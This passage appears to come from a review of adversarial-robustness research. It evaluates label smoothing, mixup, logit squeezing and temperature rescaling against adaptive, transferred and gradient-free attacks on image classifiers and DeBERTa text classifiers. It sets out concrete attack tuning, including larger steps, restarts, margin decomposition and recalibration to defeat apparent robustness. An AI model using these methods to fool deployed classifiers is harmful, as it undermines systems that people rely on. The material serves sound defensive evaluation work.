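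Fu and colleagues label the second attack AutoAttack, but it is only one of AutoAttack's four components, and running all four could only have lowered the accuracy. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training in the last column, had kept 55.09% accuracy under 20-step PGD. Both adversarially trained networks therefore lost about two percentage points between PGD and the second attack, while the smoothed network lost almost all of its accuracy.

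The starting point also mattered in a different kind of attack, which looks for a small $L_2$ perturbation and need not begin near the original image. At a budget of 140/255, the smoothed network's accuracy was 37.83% when the attack began at the original image and 8.49% when it began at a black image. The adversarially trained control's accuracy barely changed, from 43.14% to 42.12%.

Fu and colleagues conclude that label smoothing gives no real or stable robustness, but they still recommend it when a low level of protection is needed quickly and easily. That recommendation is reasonable only if attackers use standard tools at their default settings. The attack that reduced accuracy to 0.15% needs 400 steps per image, which anyone who can run PGD can easily do.

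### Mixup

Most of the evidence for mixup comes from FGSM attacks. Verma and colleagues report that a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under FGSM was 36.32% without mixup, 71.51% with ordinary mixup and 77.50% with manifold mixup. They quote 56.10% for adversarial training. On house-number images, adversarial training did better, with 72.80% against 65.91% for manifold mixup.

They also tried PGD and found no significant improvement, though they give no figure. This fits their warning that the method moves the decision boundary away from the data only in some directions.

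Their networks had passed a common check for gradient masking, in which the attacker can perturb the input without limit and should be able to reduce accuracy to zero. The squeezed CIFAR-10 network of Shafahi and colleagues also passed. The check can expose an attack that is completely broken, but passing it is weak evidence that the attack finds the worst perturbation within 8/255.

Even the gains under FGSM vary from one experiment to another. In *Puzzle Mix*, Kim, Choo and Song (2020) compared several kinds of mixup on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. On a wide residual network, accuracy under FGSM was 36.08% without mixup, 43.40% with ordinary mixup and 39.30% with manifold mixup. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another, reduced accuracy to 20.66%. On a smaller network, CutMix was slightly better than no mixup.

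Kim and colleagues' mixup method combines the most informative regions of two images. A variant adds one-step adversarial perturbations to about a tenth of the images, which makes it a weak form of adversarial training. Its accuracy was 52.82% under FGSM, the best among the full-length training runs in their comparison, but only 9.82% under seven-step PGD. Using full-strength perturbations in training raised FGSM accuracy to 56.84% but lowered PGD accuracy to 8.81%, so an improvement under FGSM can accompany a loss under PGD. Kim and colleagues did not include a conventional adversarially trained control, so mixup cannot be compared with adversarial training from these results.

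### Attacks built for one defence

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argues that no automatic procedure can replace attacks designed for a particular defence. Three of its thirteen cases are relevant to confidence penalties and mixup.

The first is an ensemble of networks whose training rewards high entropy in the combined output, much like the entropy penalty, and also rewards disagreement between members about the wrong classes. The original paper reported 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255. It had also reported better results than an adversarially trained network at a budget of 0.02, with 30.4% compared with 27.8%, which Tramèr and colleagues thought unlikely. The original attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. They improved it in stages:

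1. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%.
2. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. More steps made no further difference.
3. Running the attack three times reduced it to 7%.
4. Switching to an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original reduced it to 5%, and repeating that attack reduced it to zero.

The second stage shows why a flat curve proves little. PGD had stopped improving at 10%, even though every remaining image had an adversarial example within the budget.

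In the second case, the defence replaces cross-entropy with a loss that pulls each image's internal features towards a fixed centre for its class. The network picks the class with the nearest centre. Its largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. The attack that worked ignored the logits and moved the features directly towards the centre of a wrong class, reducing accuracy to less than 0.5% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

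Mixup Inference, the third case, blends each test image with other images and averages the network's outputs over the blends. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on an adversarially trained network that had 42.5% accuracy on its own under attack at 8/255. With blending, the original paper reported about 57% under an attack meant to be adaptive, which averaged several finished perturbations that had each been largely unsuccessful. Tramèr and colleagues instead included the blending in the gradient calculation at every step. Fifty steps of PGD then reduced accuracy to 43.9%, so the blending added at most 1.4 points.

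## Why weak attacks stall on these models

The attacks that broke label-smoothed and logit-squeezed networks mostly used the same gradients and perturbation budget as the attacks that had failed. To explain why weaker attacks stall, researchers have examined the shape of the loss surface, the gradients of individual logits and the confidence of the outputs.

### Plots of the loss surface

Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images. The full loss surface has hundreds of dimensions, too many to draw, so they picked two random patterns of plus and minus signs, with one sign per pixel, and measured the loss as they added different amounts of each pattern to the image. Networks trained with logit squeezing, clean logit pairing or adversarial logit pairing could have surfaces with many local peaks, and PGD can get stuck at any of them.

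They also ran PGD from 10,000 random starts on single MNIST images, using a network trained with clean logit pairing. With ten classes, a loss above $-\ln 0.1$ (about 2.3) guarantees a misclassification, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have a higher one. For some images, PGD passed this threshold only from a good starting point. On the networks of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, the final losses from many starts had clustered tightly.

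SPSA is an attack that estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at random nearby points, so it does not need the network's own gradients. With one start on MNIST, it left the squeezed network with 54.1% accuracy, which is lower than under default PGD but well above the figure for PGD with larger steps. Since SPSA also gets stuck, the cause is probably a difficult loss surface rather than a problem with the gradients themselves.

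However, a network with a rough loss surface can still be robust. Adversarial logit pairing could also produce such a surface, but an MNIST network trained with it still resisted an attack run from 10,000 starting points about as well as an adversarially trained network.

Shafahi and colleagues drew the same kind of plot for the first eight validation images, using their CIFAR-10 network with logit squeezing and heavy noise. They added up to 10 intensity levels of each random pattern and concluded that the surface did not seem convoluted. They also argued that extra attack steps had little effect on accuracy, although 1,000 steps with the margin loss lowered it by almost nine points.

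A plot along two random directions covers very little of the space an attacker can search. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so projecting an attack's direction onto a random plane typically preserves only about 2.6% of its length. A smooth plot is therefore weak evidence that PGD will find the worst perturbation. A rough plot is more informative, because peaks that appear along random directions are probably common. The two studies also used different datasets, budgets and penalty strengths, so both could be right about their own networks.

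### When one logit dominates the attack

An attack can also fail on a loss surface with few peaks. Many attacks maximise the margin loss $z_{\max} - z_y$, where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes and $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class. An attack can increase this loss by raising $z_{\max}$ or lowering $z_y$. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe cases in which the gradients of these two terms point in opposite directions and the larger gradient leads the attack away from any adversarial example.

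In their illustration, the attacker can move a single input value from 0 by at most 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the correct class's logit faster than the rival's, so the margin loss rises at first. An attack that follows this slope ends at +2, where the classifier is still correct. Moving left raises the rival's logit until it overtakes the correct one, so an attack that maximised only the rival's logit would have gone left and succeeded.

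For real images, Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance pixel by pixel. They keep only the pixels where the gradients of $z_{\max}$ and $-z_y$ have opposite signs, and sort them into a set $S_1$, where the gradient of $z_{\max}$ is larger, and a set $S_2$, where that of $-z_y$ is larger. They then add up the size of the combined gradient over each set:

$$r_j = \sum_{i\in S_j}\left|\frac{\partial (z_{\max}-z_y)}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad \text{imbalance ratio} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2},\,\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

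Suppose an image has three pixels, for which the gradients of $z_{\max}$ are 3, 1 and 2 and those of $-z_y$ are −1, −5 and 4. The third pixel is excluded because its two gradients have the same sign. The first contributes 2 to $r_1$ and the second contributes 4 to $r_2$, so the ratio $r_2/r_1$ is 2. Multiplying every logit by a constant doesn't change this ratio, so it isn't a measure of confidence.

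Ma and colleagues computed the ratio for several networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each. Some published defences had much higher ratios than an ordinary network or one with standard adversarial training. On four of these defences, a 20-step PGD attack that only tried to raise $z_{\max}$ succeeded more often than one that used the whole margin. On the standard adversarially trained network, using only one of the two terms weakened the attack, as expected. For one of the four defences, they plotted the margin loss along the direction that lowers the correct logit. The loss was flat in that direction and rose steeply in the opposite one, so an attacker could succeed by first raising the correct logit.

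Their "margin decomposition" attack uses this. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it targets one of the two terms, alternating between them across restarts, and then it attacks the full margin. They tested it on 17 published defences, all variants of adversarial training. On six of them, it reduced accuracy by over two points more than the best of four existing attacks. Three of those six used label smoothing, and their accuracy was 22 to 28 points lower than under PGD.

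To test whether smoothing was responsible, Ma and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with and without it, at a strength of 0.5:

| Training | FGSM | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 48.09% | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 56.88% | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 59.10% | 51.15% | 44.54% |

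Smoothing also raised the imbalance ratio, especially under ordinary training. The experiment is good evidence that label smoothing can inflate accuracy under PGD without adding robustness. It is weaker evidence that imbalance is the reason, because smoothing changes many other things about a network.

The ratio is also a poor guide to a network's robustness. MART, one of the 17 defences, had a higher ratio than two others but kept 11 and 34 points more accuracy under the new attack. Ma and colleagues point out that the ratio describes only the starting image and can fall during an attack.

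### How much imbalance explains

Fu and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of the paper, called this explanation "quite absolute" and complained that it did not say how label smoothing produces the imbalance. The later version suggests that smoothing pushes the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value, which shrinks their input gradients and leaves the correct logit's gradient dominant.

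That mechanism is incomplete. If the wrong logits always stayed equal and all the logits summed to zero, lowering the correct logit would raise every wrong one. With ten classes, the gradient of $z_{\max}$ would point the same way as the gradient of $-z_y$ and be one ninth the size. No pixel would then count towards the imbalance ratio. Something else must make the two gradients point in different directions, because equal targets for the wrong classes do not do so by themselves.

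Imbalance also cannot mislead an attack if the logits are linear, because the gradient of the whole margin then gives the best direction, however unequal its two parts are. The one-dimensional example depends on the slopes changing between 0 and −2. Imbalance is therefore one way a curved surface can mislead an attack, so it does not replace curvature as an explanation.

Some of margin decomposition's advantage over PGD may come from its larger steps. It starts with steps of twice the budget and gradually shrinks them, while the PGD attack used for comparison took steps of a tenth of the budget throughout. Two existing attacks that both target every wrong class in turn also differed in step size. On one of the label-smoothed defences, the attack with small fixed steps left accuracy at 66.30%, while the other, a component of AutoAttack that starts with large steps and adapts them, reduced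 it to 37.53%. The full AutoAttack reduced this network's accuracy to 36.46%, slightly lower than the 36.55% under an ensemble that included margin decomposition.

Fu and colleagues also found that step size matters. They wrote an attack that replaces each pixel value with an unbounded variable, so that no step can leave the budget, and ran it for 500 steps at ten different step sizes. Larger steps did much more damage than smaller ones to their label-smoothed network, while two adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to step size. Across all their tests, varying the starting point helped the attacks most, followed by larger steps, and changing the loss function helped least. They conclude that label smoothing makes gradient attacks settle at poor local solutions.

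Fu and colleagues' own explanation is also incomplete. In their one-dimensional example, smoothing narrows the range of the logits and moves the points where two logits cross further apart, so fewer crossings fall within the attacker's budget. That would make the network more robust, but an attack with varied starting points still found adversarial examples for nearly every test image. The example can therefore explain at most why fewer paths lead to an adversarial example, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they had not found the underlying cause.

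The cross-entropy loss provides part of an answer. Its input gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k \nabla_x z_k - \nabla_x z_y$$

When one rival is clearly ahead of the other wrong classes, it dominates their contribution to the sum, and the attack moves towards it. A network trained with a smoothing strength of 0.9 gives the correct class a probability of about 0.19 and each of the nine others about 0.09. If the logits add up to a constant, the gradient then reduces to $-0.9\,\nabla_x z_y$, so the attack lowers the correct logit without targeting the rival that is easiest to reach. This fits Ma and colleagues' finding that attacking the cross-entropy and attacking $-z_y$ alone had almost the same success rate on imbalanced networks. But it cannot be the full explanation, because Fu and colleagues' smoothed network also kept 74.10% accuracy against PGD with the margin loss, which does target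 the closest rival.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, argue instead that smoothing weakens the gradients used in training, which leaves the loss surface smooth close to the training images but not further away. They base this on the claim that a predicted probability is always closer to a smoothed target than to a hard one, which is false for confident networks. If the correct class has a probability of 0.99, the difference is 0.01 for a hard label and 0.74 for a smoothed target of 0.25. The surface could still be smooth only near the data, which would explain why attacks with larger steps or distant starting points do better. In their experiments, adding smoothing to one-step adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to about 75%, which they attribute to gradient masking.

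### Confidence that stops the gradient

Extreme confidence can also stall an attack simply by making the gradient zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended networks to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on US voting ballots. The task is so easy that, after rounding, the networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The probabilities then match the label exactly, so the input gradient of the cross-entropy is zero.

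With one residual network, the gradient at PGD's first step was exactly zero on all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles in the test. With a smaller network, it was zero on all the filled bubbles but none of the empty ones, where the wrong class still had an average probability of about $10^{-21}$, enough to produce a gradient. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the gradient becomes exactly zero only at a margin of roughly 100. Mahmood and colleagues avoided this problem by using a loss based on logits instead of probabilities.

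Rounding gradients to zero cannot explain the apparent robustness of label-smoothed networks. At a smoothing strength of 0.9, the best margin is only about 0.75, far below the level at which this happens. Rounding can still mask gradients in networks trained without any defence.

### Rescaled text classifiers

In text classification, both very high and very low confidence can interfere with attacks. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Then, without retraining it, they divided its logits by a constant called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 raises confidence and one above 1 lowers it, but neither changes the classifications, so the same adversarial examples still exist.

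Most text attacks try many small edits and keep those that lower the probability of the correct class. Scaling the logits up reduced the number of adversarial examples these attacks found. Accuracy rose from 20.42% to 59.29% under PWWS, which substitutes words, and from 20.11% to 65.60% under an attack that edits individual characters. Under another word-substitution attack, it rose only from 31.39% to 37.71%.

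Raina and colleagues then gave the attacker a way to undo the rescaling. The attacker chooses the temperature that best fits the model's probabilities to a set of labelled reviews. This is a standard way to calibrate a model, which means making its confidence match how often it is right. The attacker then runs the attack on this recalibrated copy and submits the resulting texts to the original model. A slower alternative is to search for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage.

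| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy under PWWS | After recalibration | With the most damaging temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 97.08% | 20.42% | not needed | not needed |
| Logits scaled up | 99.98% | 59.29% | 20.45% | 20.90% |
| Logits scaled down | 50.00% | 25.17% | 27.58% | 20.86% |
| Ordinary training with normalised gradients | 99.96% | 53.03% | 21.36% | not reported |
| Danskin's descent direction | 99.97% | 61.07% | 23.08% | 22.16% |

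Recalibration removed nearly all of the apparent gain from scaling the logits up. It did not work on the model with an average confidence of 50%, the lowest possible with two classes. Only the direct search brought that model back to its original level. Raina and colleagues suggest that calibration has trouble finding a suitable temperature when it has to lie between 0 and 1.

Their explanation is that very confident and very doubtful models give nearly the same probability for every text, so the attack gets a noisy signal about which edits help. Rounding probably causes much of this. With two classes, changing the temperature preserves the order of the probabilities, so an attack that only ranked edits by probability would make the same choices at any temperature if the arithmetic were exact. When the probabilities for many edits round to the same value, the attack can no longer rank those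 edits.

The last two rows of the table show that developers can create the same illusion by accident. Danskin's descent direction is a variant of adversarial training that had shown promise on images. Raina and colleagues traced its high confidence on text to an implementation detail: rescaling the weight gradient to a fixed length at every update. Replacing the rescaling with a cap on the gradient's length reduced average confidence from 99.97% to 97.16%. Adding the rescaling to ordinary training reproduced most of the apparent robustness.

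### Training at a high temperature

Training at a high temperature, by contrast, produced a gain in robustness that Raina and colleagues judge to be genuine. They trained the film-review model with its logits divided by 200, then recalibrated it before each attack. Its accuracy under PWWS was 31.49%, compared with 21.36% for a model trained at the normal temperature. Accuracy also rose by between 3 and 14 points under the three other attacks, while accuracy on clean reviews fell by one point.

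Raina and colleagues reason that the network compensates for the high training temperature by pushing its logits further apart, which makes the decision boundary harder to reach. Larger logits alone would not move the boundary, but the gain in robustness survived recalibration, which should have removed any effect of scale, so training probably changed the boundary too. The evidence still comes from standard attacks with one added countermeasure. Defensive distillation also relied on a high training temperature, and its robustness did not hold up against later attacks, although it used a second network and this method does not.

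Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, report much larger gains from the same idea. They trained several language models at a temperature of 10 and tested them against two standard attacks at their default settings. Under one of these attacks, TextFooler, DeBERTa's accuracy on the same film reviews rose from 9.94% to 47.84%. Label smoothing raised it to only 17.45%, and a form of PGD training that perturbs the model's internal representation of words lowered it to 5.35%. On two of their datasets, high-temperature training took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary training, while PGD took 6 to 10 times as long.

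These gains are hard to interpret because Wang and Lin do not describe any recalibration before the attacks. A model trained at a temperature of 10 and run at the normal temperature will tend to be overconfident, and overconfidence disrupted the attacks in Raina and colleagues' experiments. With recalibration, Raina and colleagues found a gain of only 8 points under TextFooler on this dataset. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of DeBERTa and different temperatures, but much of the 38-point gain may not be real. The gain was also much smaller on a set of questions about social situations, where accuracy under attack rose from 57.98% to 59.21%.

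Wang and Lin propose adding half the entropy of the model's output to the temperature. With two classes, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and about 10.35. On the film reviews, this raised DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 47.84% to 49.44%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Lower confidence and robustness

Confidence penalties appeal partly because robust networks tend to be less confident. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared each of 71 robust networks from a public leaderboard with a network of the same architecture that had no adversarial training. They measured overconfidence as the average confidence of a network's wrong predictions. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks were less overconfident, even on clean images. Under PGD, the ordinary networks were more confident when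 wrong than when right.

This comparison does not show that lower confidence causes robustness, because adversarial training could produce both. It lowers confidence because the network makes more mistakes on perturbed images. Producing either effect by other means would not necessarily produce the other.

Two of the ordinary networks support this reading. They were far less confident than the rest, in both their right and wrong predictions, but they were not robust. Their low confidence came from their design, as one normalises its internal features and final weights and the other combines three pretrained networks. The adversarially trained versions of both designs had similarly low confidence but were robust, so the difference in robustness within each pair came from the training.

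Raina and colleagues' rescaling is an even cleaner test, because it changed the classifier's confidence without changing which texts could fool it. A confidence penalty during training can change the decision boundary, but lower confidence is not evidence that it has.

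## Transferred attacks and other kinds of input change

Transferred and gradient-free attacks do not use the defended network's gradients, so they should help to show whether a confidence penalty has moved the decision boundary or only made the gradients less useful to an attacker. In practice, the results depend heavily on which network the transferred examples come from and which gradient-free method the attacker uses.

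### Two opposite results on CIFAR-10

Shafahi and colleagues ran seven steps of PGD at 8/255 on a public adversarially trained network and tested the resulting images on their own networks. A network trained with label smoothing at a strength of 0.95 and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20 classified 72.0% of the images correctly. They list 64.4% for adversarial training. Fu and colleagues computed their PGD examples on an ordinarily trained network. Their smoothed network, trained at a strength of 0.9 without noise, had an accuracy of 8.2% on these examples, compared with 85.2% for their adversarially trained control.

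Much of the disagreement comes from the source of the examples. Mądry and colleagues had already attacked one adversarially trained network from two different sources:

| Study | Network that supplied the examples | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | Adversarially trained | 72.0% (with noise) | 64.4% (copied figure) |
| Fu and colleagues | Ordinarily trained | 8.2% (no noise) | 85.2% |
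| Mądry and colleagues | Adversarially trained copy | not tested | 64.2% |
| Mądry and colleagues | Ordinarily trained copy | not tested | 86.0% |

The network in the last two rows had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. Examples from an ordinary network lowered its accuracy by about one point, and examples from a separately trained copy of itself lowered it by 23. Transferred attacks seem to work best between networks trained in the same way. In Shafahi and colleagues' comparison, the control was tested on examples from a near copy of itself, while the smoothed network was tested on examples from a network quite unlike it. Fu and colleagues' smoothed network, by contrast, probably differed from the source mainly in its training labels. In each study, the method that did worse had the harder test. A fairer test would attack every network with examples from several source networks and keep the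 most harmful result for each image.

Shafahi and colleagues also did not test the control themselves. They did not have Mądry and colleagues' network, so they copied its accuracy from the earlier paper, and the two networks may not have received the same images. Most of the smoothed network's 7.6-point lead was already present on clean images, where its accuracy was 92.9% and the control's was 87.3%. The attack lowered their accuracy by 21 and 23 points respectively.

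In Fu and colleagues' results, TRADES, the other adversarially trained control, had 88.6% accuracy under transferred PGD but only 84.9% on clean images. An attack should not raise accuracy by almost four points, so the two tests probably used different images. This discrepancy hardly matters next to the 77-point gap between smoothing and adversarial training.

Their result also undermines the smoothed network's white-box evaluation. The network had kept 74.8% accuracy under white-box PGD with 20 steps, far more than the roughly 8% it kept under the transferred attack, which had no access to its weights. A white-box attack has failed if a transferred attack beats it, because a white-box attacker can use transferred examples too. The network's true robust accuracy therefore cannot be much above 8%.

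### The part played by noise

Shafahi and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several smoothing strengths and noise levels, and only the noise level had much effect on accuracy under transferred attacks. With a noise standard deviation of 20, accuracy was about 72% whether the smoothing strength was 0.2, 0.5 or 0.95. It was 68% to 69% with a standard deviation of 30 (apart from one failed run) and about 65% with 40. Clean accuracy also fell, from about 93% to 88%. All of these networks used both noise and smoothing, so the effect of either alone can't be determined from these results.

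The MNIST experiments can. Here the examples came from an ordinary network, and the budget was 0.3:

| Training | Transferred PGD | White-box PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing 0.2, no noise | 29.3% | 0.0% |
| Smoothing 0.95, no noise | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Noise 0.5 alone | 89.7% | 11.8% |
| Noise 0.5 and smoothing 0.2 | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Noise 0.5 and squeezing 0.5 | 89.5% | 72.4% |
| Adversarial training | 96.8% | 93.2% |

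Smoothing without noise does badly, as it did for Fu and colleagues, whose methods overlap with this study's on that point. Under transferred attacks, adding a confidence penalty does not improve accuracy when the noise is 0.5, but raises it from about 81% to between 84% and 86% when the noise is 0.3.

The row for noise alone shows that testing with transferred attacks can greatly overstate robustness. That network kept nearly 90% accuracy under transferred attacks but less than 12% under a white-box attack of only 40 steps. This is probably because a perturbation computed on one network only partly matches the worst direction for another, and the rest of it acts like a random change. Noise training makes a network less sensitive to random changes but does not remove the worst direction.

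The comparison may understate adversarial training's lead. Shafahi and colleagues list accuracies of 96.08% under transferred FGSM and 96.81% under transferred PGD for the adversarially trained control. Mądry and colleagues had reported 96.8% for FGSM and 96.0% for PGD, using examples from an adversarially trained copy. The figures look copied, with the columns swapped. If so, the control was tested on examples from a network much like itself, which on CIFAR-10 was by far the harder test.

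Neither study tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with both smoothing and noise, such as the one with 72% accuracy, against attacks transferred from an ordinary source network. Noise protected MNIST networks reasonably well against such attacks, so the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy seems unlikely to fall to 8%. But the network could still have little white-box robustness.

### Gradient-free attacks

A gradient-free attack queries the target network directly, so it does not depend on how well examples transfer from another network. Mosbach and colleagues' SPSA attack left accuracy at 54.1% on their MNIST network trained with logit squeezing and 44.8% on the one trained with clean logit pairing. Both figures are at least 40 percentage points higher than under well-tuned PGD with many starting points.

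SPSA was not short of computation. It took 200 steps and evaluated 8,192 altered copies of the image at each, or about 1.6 million evaluations per image. *Square Attack*, the paper that introduced the gradient-free component of AutoAttack, did much better with at most 20,000. *Square Attack* (2019) reports the following figures for the squeezed network that Mosbach and colleagues had released, apart from the SPSA result, which is their own:

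| Attack on the squeezed MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | Uses gradients? | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, default settings | Yes | 70.6% |
| SignHunter | No | 65.7% |
| SPSA | No | 54.1% |
| Bandits | No | 37.3% |
| PGD, tuned, 10,000 starts | Yes | 5.0% |
| Square Attack, one run | No | 2.6% |

Passing one gradient-free test is weak evidence of robustness. Someone who tested the network with SignHunter alone could have wrongly concluded that it was robust to attacks both with and without gradients.

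Square Attack tries random changes to the image, whereas SPSA follows an estimated slope. It starts by adding random vertical stripes, then repeatedly picks a square at random, shifts each colour channel within it to one of the extremes of the budget, and keeps the change if it helps the attack. The shape matters because convolutional networks apply small square filters across the image, and a square patch covers more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. On an ordinary ImageNet network, changing squares instead of scattered pixels cut the average number of queries from 339 to 73.

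Square Attack is sometimes weaker than tuned PGD. On the squeezed CIFAR-10 network at 16/255, Square Attack left 7.2% accuracy, compared with 1.7% under tuned PGD. SPSA left 13.6% and Bandits 27.7%.

The black-box Square Attack, with 50 restarts, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network to 88.25%, and the best white-box attack known at the time reduced it to 88.13%. Because the two methods are so different, their close agreement is better evidence of the network's robustness than either figure alone.

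### Outside the norm and budget used in training

Adversarial training has its own version of the same problem. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3, then tested it with PGD under an $L_2$ limit. They reported good accuracy even at an $L_2$ budget of 4.5. *Square Attack* gives a very different picture of these networks:

| L2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | Square Attack |
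|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

An $L_2$ budget of 2.5 is small compared with the distance of 8.4 that results from changing all 784 pixels by 0.3, but it lets an attacker change a few pixels by much more than 0.3, for example by turning six of them from black to white. The network was not trained on such changes, and gradient masking kept PGD from finding the weakness, much as it does in networks trained with logit squeezing. Adversarial training removed gradient masking only for the kind of change used in training.

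Robustness depends on the size of the perturbation as well as its shape. Mądry and colleagues found that the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply just beyond its training budget of 0.3. At smaller budgets, the network was at least as accurate as at 0.3.

Leaderboards can hide this narrowness. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard public leaderboard, deliberately tests submitted networks with the same kinds of perturbation they were trained on. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) instead tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides attacks bounded by the usual norms, these included colour shifts, small displacements of pixels and changes to the compressed form of an image.

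Some of these attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies would be misleading. The benchmark scores a defence $h$ under an attack $P$ as

$$100\times\frac{\text{accuracy of } h \text{ under } P}{\text{accuracy under } P \text{ of a network trained against } P}$$

and then takes either the average over all attacks or the lowest value. The best average was 67.76, for a network trained against three norms at once with additional data. The best worst-case score was only 3.30. The worst case is harsh, because the strongest $L_\infty$ attack may change each pixel by about 25/255, three times the usual budget. Still, the reference networks show that training against each attack separately can do far better.

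Attacks that displace pixels were the hardest to defend against. No defence scored above 38.48 on elastic attacks, which warp the image smoothly. In a separate experiment, longer adversarial training raised the average score but lowered the worst-case score because of elastic attacks.

One entry, from Jin and Rinard (2020), used no adversarial examples in training. Their method penalises differences in which hidden units switch on for randomly perturbed copies of an image, as well as the network's overall sensitivity to its input. The entry ranked third on the worst case, with 2.47, and among the top six on average. That put it ahead of four networks of the same architecture trained with PGD or TRADES against a single norm.

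This is the best result for regularisation against unfamiliar changes, but the benchmark may not have tested the network hard enough.

Dai and colleagues left Square Attack out of the benchmark to save time, and their colour-shift and pixel-displacement attacks take only 20 steps. Such attacks have overestimated the robustness of regularised networks before. The regularised network also had 72.1% accuracy on clean images, well below that of networks trained with ordinary adversarial training.

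More recent work on adversarial training has similar findings. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when attacks on leading CIFAR-10 networks use several norms.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks against $L_\infty$ attacks at 4/255 on six small datasets, then tested them on clean images, attacks in three norms and 11 common corruptions such as blur and snow. Networks that did well on one kind of input tended to do well on the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.795 (1 would mean identical rankings). On two datasets, the best network kept more than 80% accuracy on every kind of input.

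A high correlation means that the networks' ranking carries over, but their accuracy may still change. Every network in the study also had adversarial fine-tuning, so the results may be partly due to pretraining. The two benchmarks also gave opposite results on network size. Larger networks generalised better to new changes in the 2025 study, while Dai and colleagues found that smaller ones did when they trained networks from scratch.

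### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy only slightly on easy data with a commonly used perturbation budget, and much more elsewhere. In Mosbach and colleagues' experiments, it lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to 98.9% on MNIST, from 53.0% to 41.2% on Tiny ImageNet, and from 83.0% to 65.7% on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing kept clean accuracy at 81.7%, while clean logit pairing reduced it to 73.9% and provided no robustness.

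Label smoothing lowers clean accuracy the least. Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 95.4% clean accuracy without it and 94.7% with it, compared with 86.8% for adversarial training. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 0.15% for the smoothed network and 49.1% for the adversarially trained one. If every mistake counts equally, adversarial training gives more correct answers once attackers alter more than about 14% of the inputs. Below that share, the smoothed network does better, but so would an undefended one. If a single successful attack would do serious harm, adversarial training becomes the better choice at a much lower share.

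### Common corruptions

Noise, blur, snow and heavy compression also change images, but they are not chosen to fool a particular network. A network's average sensitivity therefore matters more than its sensitivity in the worst direction, which should suit training with random noise. The gains seem narrow, though. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned image classifiers on pictures with added Gaussian noise or blur. The networks became more accurate on new images with the same family of corruption. Their accuracy did not improve or worsen on the other family, and it barely changed on clean images. The paper calls this adversarial training, but it involves no search for harmful inputs, so it is closer to training on synthetic inputs.

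Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar limit with another kind of input change. They laid semi-transparent geometric patterns over half of the training images and fine-tuned three networks on the result. The networks handled new pattern shapes but not new colours. By contrast, six human volunteers classified more than 93% of the images correctly even under the densest overlay.

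This evidence does not show whether noise or mixup beats adversarial training on common corruptions. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* tests corruptions only on adversarially fine-tuned networks. *Generalist++* (2025) compares only variants of adversarial training, using the most severe level of CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of the CIFAR-10 test set. The narrow gains from noise and blur suggest that the answer will differ between corruptions.

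The choice of network may matter more than either method. Zimmerli and colleagues measured how often corruptions, overlays and changes of style caused errors in 36 pretrained classifiers. This rate fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size and by about 3 points for each tenfold increase in training data. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these simple trends do not fully separate the two effects.

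## Training comparisons with gradient and curvature penalties

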